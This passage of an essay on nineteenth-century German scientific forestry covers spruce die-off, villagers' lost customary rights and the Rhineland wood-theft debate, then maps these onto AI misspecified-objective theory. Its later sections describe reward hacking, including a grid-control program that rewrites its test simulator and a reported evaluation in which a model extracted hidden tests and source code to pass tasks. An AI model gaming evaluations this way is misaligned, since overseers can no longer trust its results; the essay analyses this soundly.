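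These results depend on some questionable assumptions. The simulation in effect assumes that all of an owner's spruce survives or dies together, which is too pessimistic for scattered stands but close to what happened at Ebersberg. It also assumes that disasters strike beech independently of spruce, which is reasonable for bark beetles but less so for a storm that blows over both. The team also excluded the timber prices of 1991 because they considered them distorted by the previous year's hurricane. Excluding an outlier is normal, but a glut after a storm is one of the main risks an owner faces. The simulation accounts for it only by halving the revenue from destroyed stands, but the price also falls for neighbours who need to sell timber from undamaged stands.

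The mixtures in this study were also separate blocks of spruce and beech, each at least a hectare. Mixing the trees more closely could help further, and Knoke and Seifert (2008) later added its possible effects on resistance, growth and timber quality to this kind of simulation. Pretzsch describes one such effect in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests* (2005). When beetles kill a spruce that stands among beeches, the beeches grow into the space and make up part of the loss, most effectively when the species are evenly intermingled. But he also shows that a mixture can produce less wood than pure spruce. On a site where pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry wood per hectare and pure beech 480, an equal mixture produces 640 if neither species helps the other. Calamities therefore have to destroy a good deal more of the pure spruce than of the mixture before the mixture leaves more wood.

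Knoke and colleagues report that natural hazards forced 43 percent of all felling in Bavaria's state forests between 1990 and 2001. Most of that wood was presumably sold, and spruce remained the more profitable tree. But managers were bound to deliver a constant volume, and the planned forest was doing badly by that measure, because weather and beetles determined which trees were cut, and when, for almost half the felling.

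A large state can absorb some of this risk, because a storm that ruins one district may spare the next. That would be a fair reason for a Saxon finance minister to plant more spruce than a private owner with one valley. Owning forest in many districts gives less protection against a regional drought, which weakens them all at once.

### Spruce since 2018

The recent losses are of that kind. Germany had just over a billion cubic metres of standing spruce in 2022, 17 percent less than in 2012, according to figures from the fourth national forest inventory reported in Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce*. Felling and tree deaths together must have exceeded growth by roughly 20 million cubic metres a year. Part of the decline was deliberate, since many foresters are converting pure spruce to mixed forest. But by 2021, drought and beetles had killed more than 300,000 hectares of trees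 of all kinds in three years, over 2.5 percent of the country's forest, as Gabriel Popkin wrote in *Science*.

Popkin's article, which Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* reprints in part, describes a couple who bought a forest of nearly 500 hectares in 2002, covered in tall spruce they meant to sell. A storm felled many of the trees in January 2018. Three years of drought followed, and beetles spread from the fallen trees to the standing ones. The owners cut what they could, but thousands of others were doing the same, and their logs were worth less than it cost to cut and stack them. They do not expect another profit from spruce for twenty years.

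Nationally, calamity wood replaced planned harvests instead of simply adding to them. Bolte, Dunger and Rock (2026), in *How much wood can we harvest in the future?*, report that Germany's total harvest from 2012 to 2022 was 13 percent below their model's estimate of available wood. Harvests of some species and in some regions exceeded the estimate, partly because drought and beetles had forced owners to fell extra spruce. Timber-Online expects spruce to be plentiful until 2035 and then decline steeply, with both stocks and supply halved from 2050.

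Economists estimate that a warmer climate will cause large losses in forestry, though not always a net loss. Hanewinkel, Hummel and Cullmann (2010), in *Modelling and economic evaluation of forest biome shifts under climate change*, estimated that the shrinking of the area suitable for spruce in south-west Germany would reduce the value of forest land there by between 690 million and 3.1 billion euros, at 2 percent interest. Much of that loss arises because they compared spruce with beech, which is less profitable. For the whole of Europe, *Rising cost of disturbances for forestry in Europe under climate change* puts losses from fires, storms and pests at 115 billion euros now and 247 billion under severe warming, with Central Europe among the places hit hardest. It also finds that faster growth could offset the future losses in Northern and Central Europe.

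### Should the first planners have seen it coming?

These losses may count against the plan for scientific forestry without counting against the people who made it. The plan called for a constant volume with no end date. If the supply of spruce halves by 2050, the forests will not have met that goal, whatever the cause.

The early planners are much harder to blame. None of them could have known that the climate would warm, and they did not plant the trees that died. A spruce that was 80 years old in 2018 dated from 1938, and many of the dead trees were younger. Popkin describes how foresters planted more spruce and pine monocultures after the Second World War, when the country was in ruins and the Allies were demanding timber as reparations. Those foresters had over a century of storms and insect plagues to learn from, but they also had good reasons to want wood quickly.

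The early planners knew about storms and insects, however, and some of them had drawn the right conclusion. In 1828 Cotta wrote that in mixed stands "neither insects nor storms can do as much damage", in Pretzsch's translation. *Hope for the best, expect the worst* (Knocke, Axer and colleagues, 2025) credits a forester named von Berlepsch as the first to argue that planners had to allow for stands that would never reach their final harvest. He was making that argument by 1844, more than thirty years after Hartig took charge in Prussia.

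Gayer's 1886 argument holds up best because it did not depend on a prediction. He said that a forest must be able to cope with an uncertain future, and that only a mixed forest could. An official who accepted this would have been better prepared for the 2018 drought even without foreseeing climate change, though perhaps not fully, since the recent droughts have killed beech too.

He would also have paid for the protection every year until then. In the modern simulation, making a quarter of the forest beech costs about a tenth of the average return. The cost was probably higher in the 1880s, because beech was losing its market to coal. An official judged on soil rent could reasonably have refused to pay it, but one who had promised his successors a steady supply of wood had much less excuse for refusing.

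## What was lost outside the accounts, and who had objected?

Villagers lost firewood, pasture, leaf litter and wild food as German states and landowners closed their woods, and much of the country's old broadleaved woodland disappeared. The forest budgets did not count these losses, and preventing them was not part of the administrations' objective. But people, including some within the administrations, raised many of the losses that people now call unstated at the time, in provincial assemblies, newspapers and forestry journals.

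### What villagers took from the woods

Villagers used the forest mainly for grazing, cattle bedding, firewood, building timber and game, according to Achermann's *Kleine Delinquenz und deutscher Wald* (2025). Children from poor families also picked berries to sell. Scott also lists medicines, but the evidence for them is thinner, probably because nobody kept accounts of herbs. A family could keep a cow without owning a meadow by feeding her under the trees and bedding her on fallen leaves. Families also lost honour when a forester ended their long-established rights, because those rights marked their standing in the village.

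Day labourers and journeymen generally had no such rights. They took wood anyway, and they come first in the crime statistics that Achermann cites.

The rights ended in several ways. Prussian officials divided up woods that villages had held in common, and the land reforms that began in 1807 either abolished the old ties between lords and peasants or let one side buy the other out. A forest owner could, for example, pay a farmer to give up his grazing rights. A widow who had always gathered sticks because nobody stopped her had no legal right to sell, so she received no compensation.

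Achermann thinks bans and fines made smallholders and landless families considerably poorer. But he doubts that land reform alone caused the mass poverty of the period, since Prussia's population grew by about 60 percent in the decades before 1848. With that many more people looking for firewood, villagers and foresters would probably have clashed under any system.

Some of these losses came from the new forestry and others from closing the woods. Fences and fines could stop villagers from grazing pigs or gathering sticks in any wood, whether or not it was managed scientifically. Planting conifers did further damage, because spruce drops no acorns or beechnuts and lets little grass grow in its shade. Scott's "disaster for peasants" covers both kinds of loss. If a state had kept its mixed woods but guarded them just as strictly, villagers would have been spared only the harm that came from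 the change of trees.

### How gathering wood became theft

German courts had long punished wood theft more mildly than other theft. A judge named Rützell, in *Die Aenderung des bisherigen Rechtszustandes durch das Forstdiebstahlsgesetz vom 15. April 1878*, explained this as an after-effect of the time when people had held the forests in common. Each Prussian province had its own penalties for wood theft until a law of 7 June 1821 replaced them.

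Forest courts also graded the offence by whether the offender had carried the wood off on his back or needed a wagon, whether he had planned it, and whether the wood was dead, green or from an old oak. Most offenders paid a fine. Those who couldn't pay went to prison, which some of them preferred.

In 1841 the assembly of Prussia's Rhine Province debated a harsher law on wood theft. Linebaugh (2014), in *Stop Thief*, lists nine provisions that Karl Marx attacked in 1842. The bill treated picking up fallen branches as theft, like cutting a standing tree. The warden who caught an offender also decided what the wood was worth, although the forest owner employed him and could dismiss him at will. The owner received the fine on top of compensation for the damage, and could make the offender work on his roads. Anyone found with suspicious wood had to prove he had obtained it honestly.

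The courts were already handling many such cases. In the neighbouring province of Westphalia, they recorded 32,688 ordinary wood thefts in 1842, about ten times as many as all other thefts. That was one case for every 46 of the province's roughly 1.5 million people, or about one for every nine households, assuming five people in each. Thefts may have been unusually high that year, because firewood had become much more expensive the winter before.

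Books often cite a far larger figure, 180,000 cases in 1842 in the Palatinate, which belonged to Bavaria, not Prussia, and add that one person in five stood in court for a forest offence each year. Achermann traced the footnotes back to a 1989 book that gives the years as 1828 to 1833, and from there to a three-page article. The clerks had also counted each person involved as a separate case, and sometimes added the head of the household, who answered for his wife, children and servants. One armful of branches could therefore produce several cases, and the same man could appear many times in a year, so it doesn't follow that a fifth of the population was in court.

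These figures show how common the conflict was, but they are poor evidence that forestry made it worse. State foresters had to report every offence they saw, whereas eighteenth-century landlords' courts had acted only when somebody complained, so better reporting must account for part of any recorded increase. Achermann finds that complaints about wood theft before the reforms hardly differed from those after them.

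### What Marx objected to

Marx made his case in *Debates on the Law on Thefts of Wood*, five articles published in the Rheinische Zeitung in the autumn of 1842. He argued that a person who cuts a growing tree injures it, and a person who takes felled logs takes something the owner has worked on. But a fallen branch has already separated from the tree, he reasoned, so whoever picks it up takes nothing the owner still held. To call all three acts theft was therefore to write a lie into law. He also warned that if people see others punished for something they don't regard as a crime, they will stop believing that punishment has anything to do with crime.

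His other argument was historical. Many medieval woods had been neither fully private nor fully common. When reformers sorted them into the categories of Roman law, they turned the lord's rights into ownership and forgot the rights of the poor, which were undocumented and rested on custom. Marx compared this with the closing of the monasteries. The monasteries received some compensation, he wrote, while the poor who had lived on their alms received none.

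Marx called this way of thinking "one-sided", though he also admired what it could do. In the blog post *one-sided world* (2009), Roger Gathmann reads the passage alongside Scott's parable, and the two fit together because the lawyers simplified ownership much as the foresters simplified the trees. But Marx was writing about property and punishment, not spruce, and many of the woods belonged to private landowners or communities. His articles are good evidence that people contested the villagers' exclusion, but weak evidence against the state foresters' planting plans. As Linebaugh notes, they also contain little information about how much wood people took.

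The assembly had heard much of the case before Marx made it. One deputy from the towns wanted gathering dry wood to be treated as a minor offence, arguing that prison would turn honest people into criminals. Another deputy replied that people in his district cut gashes in young trees, waited for them to die and then collected them as fallen wood. Marx responded sarcastically. The problem was real, because a warden who stops a woman carrying dry branches can't tell what killed them, but that doesn't justify treating every gatherer as a thief.

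The exchange about berries is harder to excuse. One deputy spoke up for the poor children who had picked bilberries and cranberries for as long as anyone could remember. Another argued for ending the custom because the berries now had a price, and traders in his area were already sending them to Holland by the barrel.

The deputies kept the word "theft" in the law's title. The Prussian government was milder on at least one point. It had insisted on appointing wardens for life, to protect its subjects from wardens who depended on the owner's favour. Several deputies wanted that safeguard removed.

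### Old oaks and what lived in them

The ecological losses are harder to count, because nobody surveyed the beetles and lichens of a wood before felling it. Mölder, Schmidt and Meyer (2017), in *Forest management, ecological continuity and bird protection in 19th century Germany*, explain that many woodland species, including certain beetles, slugs, mosses, lichens and fungi, can live only where there have always been very old trees and dead wood. Oaks are especially valuable because they can live for 300 to 900 years. Once foresters have cleared the old trees from a district, such species may have no habitat there until new trees grow old, and replacing a 400-year-old oak takes as long as five rotations of Saxon spruce.

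Many of these oaks stood in woods where villagers grazed their animals. After the grazing rights ended, owners felled the oaks and replaced them with fields or better timber. The cattle that Fernow blamed for ruining the old woods had therefore also helped maintain some of the richest habitats in the country. A policy that protected young trees from cows could be good for the soil but bad for villagers and rare beetles.

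Foresters noticed that old trees were disappearing. Mölder and colleagues read every volume of a leading German forestry journal from 1825 to 1900 and found 215 relevant items on old trees, hollow trees and birds. Reports on ancient trees were frequent in the 1820s and 1830s, became rare after 1860 and stopped in the early 1880s. This was partly because few such trees remained, and partly because of the spread of soil rent, which favoured young conifers over old trees. Gustav Heyer, who became the journal's editor in 1856, also cared more for forest economics than for old trees. The counts reflect what an editor chose to print, so they are better evidence of the profession's interests than of what happened in the woods.

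### Niemann and von Berg

In 1815, when many of the spruce forests were still only planned, August Niemann, who taught forestry in Schleswig-Holstein, objected to converting broadleaved woods to conifers. He said this would alter the "whole natural character" of a region, and he wanted foresters to preserve its oaks and beeches as nature's most beautiful gift to the homeland. He also asked for veteran trees to be kept as "venerable monuments" and regretted the felling that followed the end of use rights.

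Niemann argued from beauty and local attachment. He did not predict that spruce would exhaust the soil or blow down, so later yield figures are no test of his argument. His protest shows that a forester of 1815 could see what conversion would destroy. But his duchies were under the Danish crown, and the protest doesn't show that anyone in Berlin or Dresden had considered the point and rejected it.

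The same excuse doesn't apply to Edmund von Berg. He had argued for keeping broadleaved woodland in 1834, while he was a forester in the Kingdom of Hanover, and in 1844 he published a book on how spruce and pine were displacing it across northern Germany. According to its title, the book examined the matter from the standpoint of forestry and the national economy, so he was arguing in his colleagues' own terms as well as defending something they had left out. He directed the Tharandt academy from 1845 to 1866.

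A man who had publicly opposed the spread of conifers thus trained Saxony's foresters for two decades, during which the state's officials began to manage by soil rent. From 1847 he also organised a survey of remarkable trees in the Saxon state forests, to record them for science and save the rare ones. Sparing a few famous oaks cost the treasury almost nothing, but keeping whole broadleaved forests might have cost it a good deal of income.

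Von Berg's support for forests also had limits. In 1856 a congress of German farmers and foresters in Prague adopted his programme, which reserved unconditional protection for land that could grow nothing but trees. Achermann connects the programme with a growing worry that foresters who ignored the poor would provoke more damage than they prevented.

### What the foresters could say in reply

The foresters had a serious answer to the villagers. Litter raking and grazing had impoverished much of the land, and if cattle keep eating the seedlings, a wood will eventually have no trees. August von Haxthausen, a Westphalian nobleman, put the owners' case in 1829. He wrote that farmers with a right to some of the wood always went beyond it, that they damaged good timber so that it would count as the kind they could take, and that one would almost need a forester for every tree. He claimed that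 woodland burdened with such rights earned its owner less than the same land would as bare sheep pasture. Farmers also resisted new planting, because owners closed young stands to cattle and so reduced the grazing.

Haxthausen had an obvious stake in the matter, but the conflict he described was real, because a hectare could not grow young trees and feed a village's cattle in the same years.

The foresters could also argue that they were serving the public. Townspeople needed timber for houses, mines needed props, and Hartig's rule gave future generations a claim on the forest. Villagers who stripped a wood bare would have left their own grandchildren without firewood. Many holders of formal rights were farmers with herds, so defending custom did not always mean defending the poorest.

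This reply is much stronger on litter and grazing than on fallen branches and berries, whose removal probably did the trees far less harm. Taking branches probably still did some, since some German foresters of the 1920s left twigs on the ground as manure. The reply also doesn't settle who should have borne the loss. If the whole country gained from closing a wood, the treasury could have paid everyone who lost by it, including people without documents. Officials did sometimes pardon offenders, set up wood depots or hand out free wood when prices were high, so they evidently knew who depended on the forest. But this help was a favour, and a family had no right to demand its winter fuel in a year when officials were less generous.

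### Unimagined, unpriced or refused

The planners could not have foreseen some of the losses. When Cotta began reorganising the Saxon forests in 1811, no one could have told him how fungi and soil animals feed a tree, because Müller's work on humus was more than sixty years away. Nor did anyone yet speak of biological diversity. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, points out that foresters were arguing about single-species stands long before that term existed, but mostly because they worried about disease and tired soil. Later planners had less excuse. By 1917 the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman was describing the soil to the general public as a workshop full of worms, insects, fungi and bacteria. In 1922 he called pure conifer plantations on old beech land "abominations", though he too wanted the forests to yield more wood.

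Even then, few people cared about species that had no use. Foresters campaigned successfully for birds that ate caterpillars, while their journal classed ravens and eagle-owls as harmful. As late as 1893, one contributor called a forest with rotting logs an embarrassing sight. No one spoke up for the beetles in those logs, so their value did go unstated.

Other values were familiar but had no price. In 1819 a forester named von Sponeck asked his colleagues to leave old hollow trees standing for the birds and bats that nested in them. In 1865 the zoologist Constantin Gloger wanted governments to order it. An anonymous reviewer replied, "No efficient forester will, where the wood has an acceptable price, let trees decay", and recommended nesting boxes. Such a forester understood what would be lost, but he felled the tree because he could price only the timber. Carl Gieseler, a head forester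 in Hanover, had learned to fell hollow trees in the 1830s. By 1894, after watching useful birds decline for decades, he thought this had been a mistake. Another forester admitted in 1897 that he had often tried to fool his supervisor to save trees with nest holes.

Water and climate also fell outside the accounts, although it is less clear that forestry harmed them. Foresters argued throughout the period about whether woods improved the climate. Most thought they did, but one, Liebich, claimed that ploughed land made it milder. That argument was about the effect of having forests at all, so it doesn't count against spruce plantations, which are also forests.

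Gatherers claimed the villagers' firewood in the woods every day, deputies defended that claim in the assembly, and judges had recognised it in their milder sentences. The people with power decided against it. They may have been right about the litter and wrong about the berries, but either way they were choosing between interests, not merely failing to notice or price the firewood. Calling that choice an oversight makes it sound more innocent than it was. Much the same is true of the broadleaved woods in Saxony after 1845, where the person who objected ran the academy.

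Old trees could survive where the objectors had more power. In the Eilenriede, a forest owned by the city of Hanover, foresters kept many ancient oaks and beeches that they would have felled under their own principles. The forester Gustav Kraft wrote in 1893 that the townspeople had a different opinion. Mölder and colleagues describe something similar in Silesia, where the public's taste for painters and poets saved old oaks in several districts. The foresters in these places had the same training as their colleagues elsewhere and no better way of measuring beauty.

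Fuller accounts would not have protected the villagers' access to firewood either. The Rhineland bill already required the warden to put a price on the wood he caught people taking, so that the owner could collect that amount.

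## Is the loss of unstated values a case of a misspecified objective?

Some of the loss is a case of a misspecified objective. Where timber and other uses competed for the same land, a mathematical model from AI research describes the loss well: pressure for timber first improves the forest and then displaces everything else. But the model doesn't explain why officials banned uses that did almost no harm to the timber. It also doesn't settle the cases in which people asked for something and the state refused.

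### Following the written goal

An objective is misspecified when the goal written down for a system omits or misweights something that the system's designers or others value. The system then causes harm by pursuing the written goal effectively.

The gap arises because engineers can't hand a computer their wishes. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives the example of a program that labels pictures. Its makers want it to label pictures it has never seen. What they give it is an *objective function*, a formula that scores its guesses on pictures whose labels they already know, and training adjusts the program to improve that score. If the formula is a good stand-in for the wish, improving one improves the other. If it's a poor one, training improves the score anyway. (A system can also come to pursue something other than the objective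 its makers wrote, which is a separate fault.)

A poor stand-in for the intended goal can lead to *reward hacking* or *negative side effects*. In reward hacking, in the narrow sense, the system exploits a loophole and leaves the intended task undone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats a standard example, a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards, without ever finishing the race. With a negative side effect, the system does the task but damages something its designers left out of the objective. German foresters did grow the wood, so if the villagers' lost pasture fits either category, it is a side effect.

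### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. In their model, one robot acts for one person, who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and all of them share a resource limit. Once she reaches that limit, she can have more of one attribute only by accepting less of another.

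She can't list everything she cares about, so the objective she gives the robot names only some of the attributes:

her true value = U(all *L* attributes), within the resource limit

what the robot maximises = Ũ(the *J* attributes she named), where *J* is smaller than *L*

The robot then changes the world step by step until its own score is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could cut it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

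The theorem doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since she may be able to live with the minimum. Their second theorem gives conditions for serious harm. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.) Then, for any level of value, the person ends up below it if the minimum for some unnamed attribute is low enough, whichever attributes she named and whatever route the robot takes.

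The first condition sounds exotic, but they show that some fairly ordinary assumptions guarantee it:

- Each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, relative to what it uses up, the more of it she already has, and its worth eventually shrinks towards nothing.
- Her total value is a sum of separate contributions, and so is the total use of resources.
- Every extra unit of anything uses at least some fixed amount of the shared resource.

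Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers name only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, eventually dropping below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers named.

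### A hundred hectares

The same thing happens in a forest with only two attributes. Suppose a district has 100 hectares, of which *t* are for timber and *c* for common use, meaning pasture, firewood and wild food. True value is √t + √c, so the first hectares of each use add the most value. The forester's stated value is √t alone, and he starts with 20 hectares of timber.

| Timber (hectares) | Common use (hectares) | Stated value | True value |
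|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At the start, timber is scarce and common land plentiful. Converting one more hectare adds 0.11 to the value of timber and takes 0.06 from the value of common use, so the forester is right to convert it. At 50 hectares the gain and the loss are equal, and every hectare he converts after that does net harm. The last one adds 0.05 and takes away 1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the general claim that optimisation will do very large damage to whatever the objective omits in return for very small gains in what it includes.

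The early success and the later harm both come from the instruction to grow more timber. An inspector who visited when the forest had 40 hectares of timber would have found that both true value and stated value had risen. The forester could never detect the later harm from his own figures, because they track stated value, which keeps rising to the end.

Experiments on AI systems have produced a similar curve. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a system increasingly hard against a learned score that stood in for human judgment. The score kept rising, while what the study treated as true performance peaked and then declined. That measure came from the scores of a second, fixed model rather than from people, so the experiment shows how one stand-in diverges from another.

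How bad the ending is depends on what timber is worth. If a hectare's contribution to timber counts three times as much, true value is 3√t + √c. It starts at 22.4, peaks at 31.6 with 90 hectares of timber, and is still 30 when common use has disappeared. The forester has overshot, but the district is much better off than when he began. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that pursuing a proxy harder doesn't always reduce the thing people wanted. Someone who thinks a country building mines and cities needed props and beams far more than pasture can therefore accept the first theorem and still deny that Germany lost by the change.

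The loss in this example also has a limit, since common use can't fall below zero hectares and true value never drops below 10. That understates the loss for a family that needs firewood to survive the winter, because the square root makes the last of the firewood valuable but not essential.

### Naming common use is not enough

The forester's formula left out *c*, but adding it might not solve the problem, because the formula could still give it the wrong weight. Neth (2026) criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only objectives that omit attributes altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism and studies objectives that include every attribute but give them the wrong weights.

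Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant run by a program whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The program can still end up serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. More generally, they prove that for any state in which you can't have more of one attribute without less of another, some objective that rewards every attribute will lead exactly there.

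In the forest, every way of dividing all 100 hectares is a state of this kind. Suppose an official counts both uses but treats a hectare of timber as worth two of common use, however much there is of either. His objective is 2t + c. Each hectare he converts to timber raises it by 1, so he converts them all, and true value falls to 10, the same as if he had ignored common use. If he instead maximises 3√t + √c, he stops at 90 hectares of timber. True value, which is still √t + √c, is then 12.6, lower than when he started.

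This matters for German forestry because ledgers usually value things at fixed rates. An accountant who enters pasture at last year's rent will keep approving its conversion unless he raises the rent in his books as pasture becomes scarce. Forest budgets that included the villagers' uses might therefore have slowed the loss of those uses or had no effect, depending on how the clerks set the prices and how often they revised them.

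Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist, as they themselves stress. They don't estimate how often a designer would stumble on one.

### Where the uses competed, and where they didn't

The model fits best where timber and the unstated values competed for the same land. A hectare of closed spruce could not also be pasture, and an old oak took up ground on which a forester could have grown several crops of timber. Lichens could disappear without anyone wanting to get rid of them. As long as officials wanted more timber and nobody put a value on dead wood, foresters had a reason to take a little more of it with each new working plan.

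The idea of a misspecified objective fits the case of the bilberries badly. Children who picked them took little or nothing from the timber harvest, so a forester who wanted only timber had no reason to stop them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot *efficient* if it reduces an unnamed attribute only to raise a named one, and a timber grower who was efficient in this sense would have left the children alone. The Rhineland deputy who wanted to end their custom had noticed that the berries could now be sold, so he was pursuing a gain other than timber, and the children would lose by it.

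Fallen branches are a mixed case, because a ban on gathering them also helped protect young trees from people who killed the trees for firewood.

### A forest that never reached the extreme

The robot in the model keeps going until it can't improve its score any further, a point German foresters never came close to reaching. Villagers went on grazing and gathering in woods too large to police, and the citizens of Hanover kept their old trees. In terms of the table, a real district might have stopped at 60 hectares of timber, which would have left it better off than at the start, or at 85, which would have left it worse off. Nobody has measured common use well enough to say which was typical, so we can't tell from the theorem about the final state whether a particular district gained or lost.

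In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. They think the danger comes from very capable systems, because only these can find the extreme outcomes that score well on a flawed objective and ruin everything else. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. Their example of the danger is a program that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable enough program loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

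Its owners could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for how much the designer would have to tell the system about her preferences to make it safe. It works roughly like this:

information needed ≈ information that picks out one safe outcome ÷ chance that a given outcome is attainable

The division is needed because the safe outcome she describes may be impossible, so she has to describe enough others to fall back on. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, so that picking one out takes about 20 bits, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. She then has to supply on the order of ten million bits. For a realistic coding program, they suggest, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to list millions or billions of them.

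The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This is far from true of people. An official who knows that a village needs firewood can work out that it also needs a way to carry the wood home. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the burden would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also say that most reward hacking so far has been benign.

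If they are right, a designer who can't fully describe what she wants should limit what the system can do. They show, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that even a little information about her preferences can improve on the starting point if the objective is well chosen and the system pursues it with limited force. The same is true of the hundred hectares. A forester who can convert at most half the district brings it to its best state, while one who can convert more does damage under the same instructions. Poor fences and too few wardens limited what foresters could do, and may have protected villagers better than any clause in a working plan.

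Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the objective doesn't name. In the example, all the land is already in use, so this rule keeps common use at 80 hectares and timber at 20, and nothing improves. The rule would have worked better on the treeless patches that Saxon foresters filled, where timber could grow without displacing much else.

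The other remedy is to revise the objective along the way. At each review, the person names the attributes where a small increase would benefit her most for the resources it uses. At 20 hectares that is timber, so the forester's original instruction was correct. At 50 hectares, another hectare of either use would benefit her equally, so she tells the forester to stop, which leaves the district at its best point. For this to work, the robot must make only small changes between reviews, and the person must see the whole state of the world each time.

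Forestry met the first requirement better than almost any other enterprise, since trees take decades to grow and planners revised their figures every six or ten years. But these revisions concerned only wood. Anyone who reviews only the stated objective will find it improving, as in the table, and recommend more of the same.

### High scores without the work

Recent AI systems have provided many examples of reward hacking in the narrow sense. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). It reports such results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

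METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

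| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

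A score that checks only the final answer is a misspecified measure, because it can rise without the model doing any of the intended work. But OpenAI didn't train the model on that test score, so the evaluation doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. Some of the tasks also ruled out the methods the model used. In those cases METR had written down what it wanted, and only the raw score omitted it.

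Spruce planting differs a good deal from this, because the plantations supplied real pit props and beams, while a cheated test leaves no working software. The closest forestry equivalent is a manager who meets this year's revenue target by felling twice what the forest grows. METR could also correct its score by looking for the cheating and marking it as failure. It knew what it wanted and had every reason to insist on it. Prussian officials could also see who was losing firewood, but they had less reason to count that loss.

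### Whose value is the true value?

The theorem covers one person's preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave how to combine several people's preferences to future work, but this matters a great deal in the case of the forest. The table below shows how the same hundred hectares look from three positions.

| Timber (hectares) | Treasury, which wants only timber (√t) | Villagers, who want only common use (√c) | Both, added together |
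|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The objective is not misspecified for the treasury, which wanted timber and got as much as the land could hold. The villagers lose from the first hectare, even in the early stretch when the total is improving. The objective is misspecified only for someone who thinks both columns should count. The model assumes that they should be added with equal weight, which is a moral decision.

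LaCroix, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, separates the technical problem of getting a system to pursue the right values from the normative problem of deciding which values those are. He treats the technical problem as one of delegation, in which a *principal* appoints an *agent* to act for him, and argues that such problems come mainly from unequal information. If the principal knew everything the agent knows, he could write a contract that secured what he wanted. In the forests, the state was the principal and the foresters were its agents, while the villagers had appointed nobody. When the Rhineland assembly debated wood theft, the deputies had already heard who gathered the branches and why, so better information would not have changed the bill much.

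One could reasonably object that a government is supposed to act for its subjects, so the villagers may have been principals too, and the state gave its foresters an objective that betrayed them. The definition of a misspecified objective allows for this, since it includes things that people other than the designers value. LaCroix mentions a similar case in AI, where a profit-seeking research group builds a system that harms part of society. But if the makers knew about the harm and accepted it, stating their own wishes perfectly would not remove it. The people harmed would need a vote, a legally enforceable right, or compensation, and a designer cannot supply any of these by adding a term to a formula.

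The hollow trees fit the theory better than the firewood does. Gieseler, the head forester who regretted felling them, had followed a rule that left out something he himself came to value, though he did not realize this for about sixty years.

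## Is the failure to sustain yields a case of a proxy goal?

The failure to sustain yields is probably not a case of a proxy goal. Where spruce yields fell, the foresters still wanted a lasting harvest, but they relied on a false assumption about the soil and on a measure that no longer reflected that aim. Calling this a proxy goal would require evidence that they had come to want the measure for its own sake. The best candidate for such a goal in German forestry is neatness, which Scott thinks foresters came to value in itself.

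### Goals that nobody wrote down

A proxy goal is one that a trained system comes to pursue because it correlated with reward in training, even though it is not the goal the system was trained for. This can happen even if the written objective has no flaw, because training rewards behaviour, and two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

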